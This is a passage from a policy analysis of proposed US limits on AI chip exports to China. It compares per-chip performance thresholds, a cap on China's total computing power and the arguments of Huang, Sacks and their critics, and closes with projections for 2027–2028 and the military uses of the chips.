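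Using all four measures could also produce odd results. American chips fit more computing into each square millimetre because TSMC's manufacturing is better. Suppose Huawei reaches a TPP of 32,000 with the 960PR, and American chips may exceed its performance density by 10%. The H200, with a density of 19.4, would qualify only if the 960PR's processor dies covered no more than

1.1 × 32,000 ÷ 19.4 ≈ 1,800 square millimetres.

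If Huawei used more silicon than that, the rule would block the H200 because it delivers more performance per unit of chip area, even though the 960PR was twice as fast. A density test is useful for catching small chips that a buyer could combine, but much less useful for comparing chips from different factories.

Moolenaar's limit also depends on how well other controls work. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the MATCH Act, part of the same defence package, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. If that slowed Huawei, the limit would rise more slowly.

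### A cap on total computing power

A chip that is only slightly better than Huawei's can still add a lot to China's computing power if Nvidia sells far more of them than Huawei can make. Moolenaar therefore paired his threshold with a cap on China's total computing power, to prevent what he called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". Under the cap, chips made in China and chips sold there could together have no more than 10% as much computing power as the United States has.

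The allowance for new sales would be

10% of US computing power − computing power already in China.

The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year. If that growth continues and three-quarters of the capacity is in the United States, a cap of 10% of US capacity would be about 2.9 million at the end of 2026. By ChinaTalk's estimates, China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents before the first licensed H200s arrived. Those H200s and some newly made Chinese chips would bring the total to about 2 million, leaving room for about 900,000 more.

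If BIS also counted the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent abroad, there would be no room left under the limit. Moolenaar's letter doesn't mention rented or smuggled chips when it defines the total, and smuggled chips are inherently hard to count. Two recent measures could help count them. Faisal reports that the Chip Security Act, the third bill in the defence package, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia has also said it will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits.

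The measure a cap uses matters as much as its size. A buyer could fill an allowance of 900,000 H100-equivalents, measured by TPP, with 6 million H20s, which together would have the memory bandwidth of about 7.2 million H100s. A cap meant to cover inference would have to count bandwidth separately.

The AI OVERWATCH texts contain a looser version of the same idea. BIS would have to certify, for every licence, that the sale would not harm America's lead in total installed processing power. The texts do not specify how large the lead should be, so two administrations could apply the same words very differently.

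### Which chips could China buy in 2028?

The comparison below uses the same assumptions for every design:

- Nvidia ships its planned Feynman generation in 2028.
- Huawei launches the 960DT and 960PR in 2027 with the performance it has announced.
- Each January, American officials count Chinese chips launched by the end of the previous year. They leave out the 910C because many of its parts came from abroad.
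- "Marginally better" means up to 10% better in TPP and memory bandwidth. Density and link speed are left out.
- World computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, with three-quarters of it in the United States.
- China has 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and adds 1 million of its own each year, somewhat more than Huawei's output in 2026.

| Design | Limit in January 2027 | Best American chips allowed | Limit in December 2028 | Best American chips allowed |
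|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, SAFE bill | TPP 4,800, 4.1 TB/s | H20 | unchanged | H20 |
| Fixed, January 2026 rule | TPP 21,000, 6.5 TB/s | H200, MI325X | unchanged | H200, MI325X, new chips below both limits |
| Two generations behind Nvidia | Hopper | H200 | Blackwell | B300 |
| 10% above China's best | TPP 8,800, 4.4 TB/s | H20, A100 | TPP 35,200, 10.6 TB/s | H200, MI325X, B30A |
| China's total at 10% of America's | 0.9 million H100-equivalents | any, such as 100,000 Rubins | 15.8 million H100-equivalents | any, such as 1.8 million Rubins |

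The last figure assumes that China buys no American chips in the meantime. Counting the 910C would raise Moolenaar's limit for January 2027 to a TPP of about 13,200, which is still too low to allow the H200.

Moolenaar's limit starts much stricter than the January rule but becomes looser in 2028, when it would admit a chip like the B30A, which Trump refused to let China buy in 2025. Much of the increase in the limit comes from the 960PR's 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, the format most training still uses, the 960PR would be no faster than the 960DT, and the B30A would be about 25% faster than the 960PR. Regulators who wanted to limit training would do better to compare the chips at 8 bits.

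The cap on the total changes most, because it grows with American data centres. If world capacity only doubled each year, the allowance at the end of 2028 would be about 5 million H100-equivalents instead of 15.8 million. Both are far more than China has today. Moolenaar asks in his letter for an "ever-widening gap". A 10% cap would widen the gap in absolute terms, but could still let Chinese companies build very large clusters of the newest chips. The cap needs a per-chip limit as well, and Moolenaar proposed using the two together.

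A fixed annual quota would instead shrink as a share of American capacity. One million H100-equivalents would be about 3% of that capacity at the end of 2026 and 0.5% two years later.

### Huang and Sacks on why to sell older chips

Jensen Huang argues that America is stronger when other countries build on its technology. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), prepared for the Senate Banking Committee, he also says that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than anyone else. He describes licensed sales to China as a way to keep American influence there. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser when Trump cleared the H200, defended the sales on similar grounds. Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026) reports that Sacks opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act.

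They argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write software for CUDA, which makes it harder for them to switch to Huawei. They also say that revenue from sales to China helps pay for Nvidia's research, and that every order Nvidia gets deprives Huawei of money and users that would help it improve.

In his letter, Moolenaar agrees that direct sales can keep Chinese companies reliant on American hardware. He disagrees with Huang mainly about how good the chips should be. Others oppose the trade itself. The economist Oren Cass, quoted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, says that selling the chips would give up a critical American advantage for short-term profit. EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said the United States should not sell China powerful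 chips or the equipment to make them.

Critics make two replies. One is that Beijing will favour Chinese chips whatever Washington allows, so sales cannot keep the market for Nvidia. The other is that China is short of computing power, so American chips add to its total instead of replacing Huawei's:

gain in China's computing power = American chips bought − Chinese chips that go unmade as a result.

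If Huawei can sell everything it makes, the second term is close to zero.

The two replies are hard to reconcile, because if Beijing turns American chips away, too few will arrive to add much to China's total. Both can be true only if Beijing lets in the chips it needs most and keeps the rest of the market for Huawei.

### How Chinese buyers and officials have behaved

Beijing did roughly that in 2026, when it let in limited numbers of H200s for training and steered inference towards Chinese chips. The H200s therefore did work that Huawei's chips would have done badly, and Huawei probably lost few orders to them.

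Huawei's shortage of chips supports the same conclusion. While it lasts, if Tencent buys an H200, another customer can buy the Huawei chips that Tencent would have ordered. Large imports could still hurt Huawei later if they lowered prices or discouraged investment in new factories, but Beijing can prevent that by limiting imports, as it has done.

The argument about software has more support. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s even though Huawei's Ascend chips were also on sale, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after it failed to train a model on Ascend. This suggests Nvidia could have kept many of its Chinese customers for years if both governments had let it. Huang can also point out that Beijing turned against the H20 only after Washington had cut off the supply.

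But licensed sales were only part of what kept Chinese developers on CUDA, since they also used it on smuggled chips and in rented data centres abroad. If the November 2026 rule closes off much of that rented capacity, it may do more than the end of H200 shipments to push them towards Huawei's software. DeepSeek had already released Ascend versions of its low-level code in September, before the rule or the end of shipments.

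The revenue argument was weak by late 2026. Licensed sales to China were about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October, and demand for its newest chips was well above supply. Selling all the H200s held in Hong Kong would bring in about 14% of one quarter's revenue, a large sum, but Nvidia's research budget hardly depends on it.

Huang's argument fits the H20 in 2024 much better than the H200 in 2026. By 2026, Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, but Beijing decided how many they could have and what they could use them for.

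### Armies and factories need many adequate chips

All of this is about competition between AI companies, but a military or a manufacturer mostly wants to use a finished model and may not need the best one. Two examples in Moolenaar's letter would not require the newest chips. He raises the possibility of China selling Iran military systems based on DeepSeek R1, a model released in January 2025, or drone swarms that use AI to navigate and choose targets.

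A rough calculation shows how far older chips go. In SemiAnalysis' test, each H200 produced 1,591 tokens a second on R1 while giving every user 50 tokens a second, so one chip could serve about 32 people at once. Ten thousand H200s could serve

10,000 × 1,591 ÷ 50 ≈ 318,000 people at the same time.

That is probably enough for a lot of military planning, translation and intelligence analysis, and it would take well under 1% of the computing power already in China. AI agents with long inputs need much more per user, but even a tenfold increase would be manageable. An H200 can draw up to 700 watts, which is too much for a small drone, so the drone has to run a small model on a small processor. Both the SAFE and AI OVERWATCH texts exempt chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

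A limit based on lag therefore does little to stop the Chinese military from using AI. Holding China two generations behind makes military AI more expensive, but armies can usually pay for it. The cap on total computing power wouldn't stop it either, since the military's needs would fit easily inside any cap that left room for commercial use. The remaining option is to control who gets the chips. The AI OVERWATCH texts would make BIS certify that a buyer has not supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and will not do so in future. BIS would find it very hard to certify this honestly for a large Chinese cloud company, and a strict reading could end H200 sales regardless of the performance limits.

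Industry is different because it needs far more computing capacity. Using AI in millions of offices and factories could take many times what China has now. A cap on total capacity would slow that adoption, while a lag in chip performance would mainly raise the electricity bill and the number of chips required.

A lag in chips could still matter militarily through its effect on the models that Chinese companies can train. Better models make better weapons and cyber tools, and training them takes large amounts of computing power. If two militaries use AI agents against each other, the one with the stronger model or more agents may win, even if the other's chips are adequate for ordinary work.
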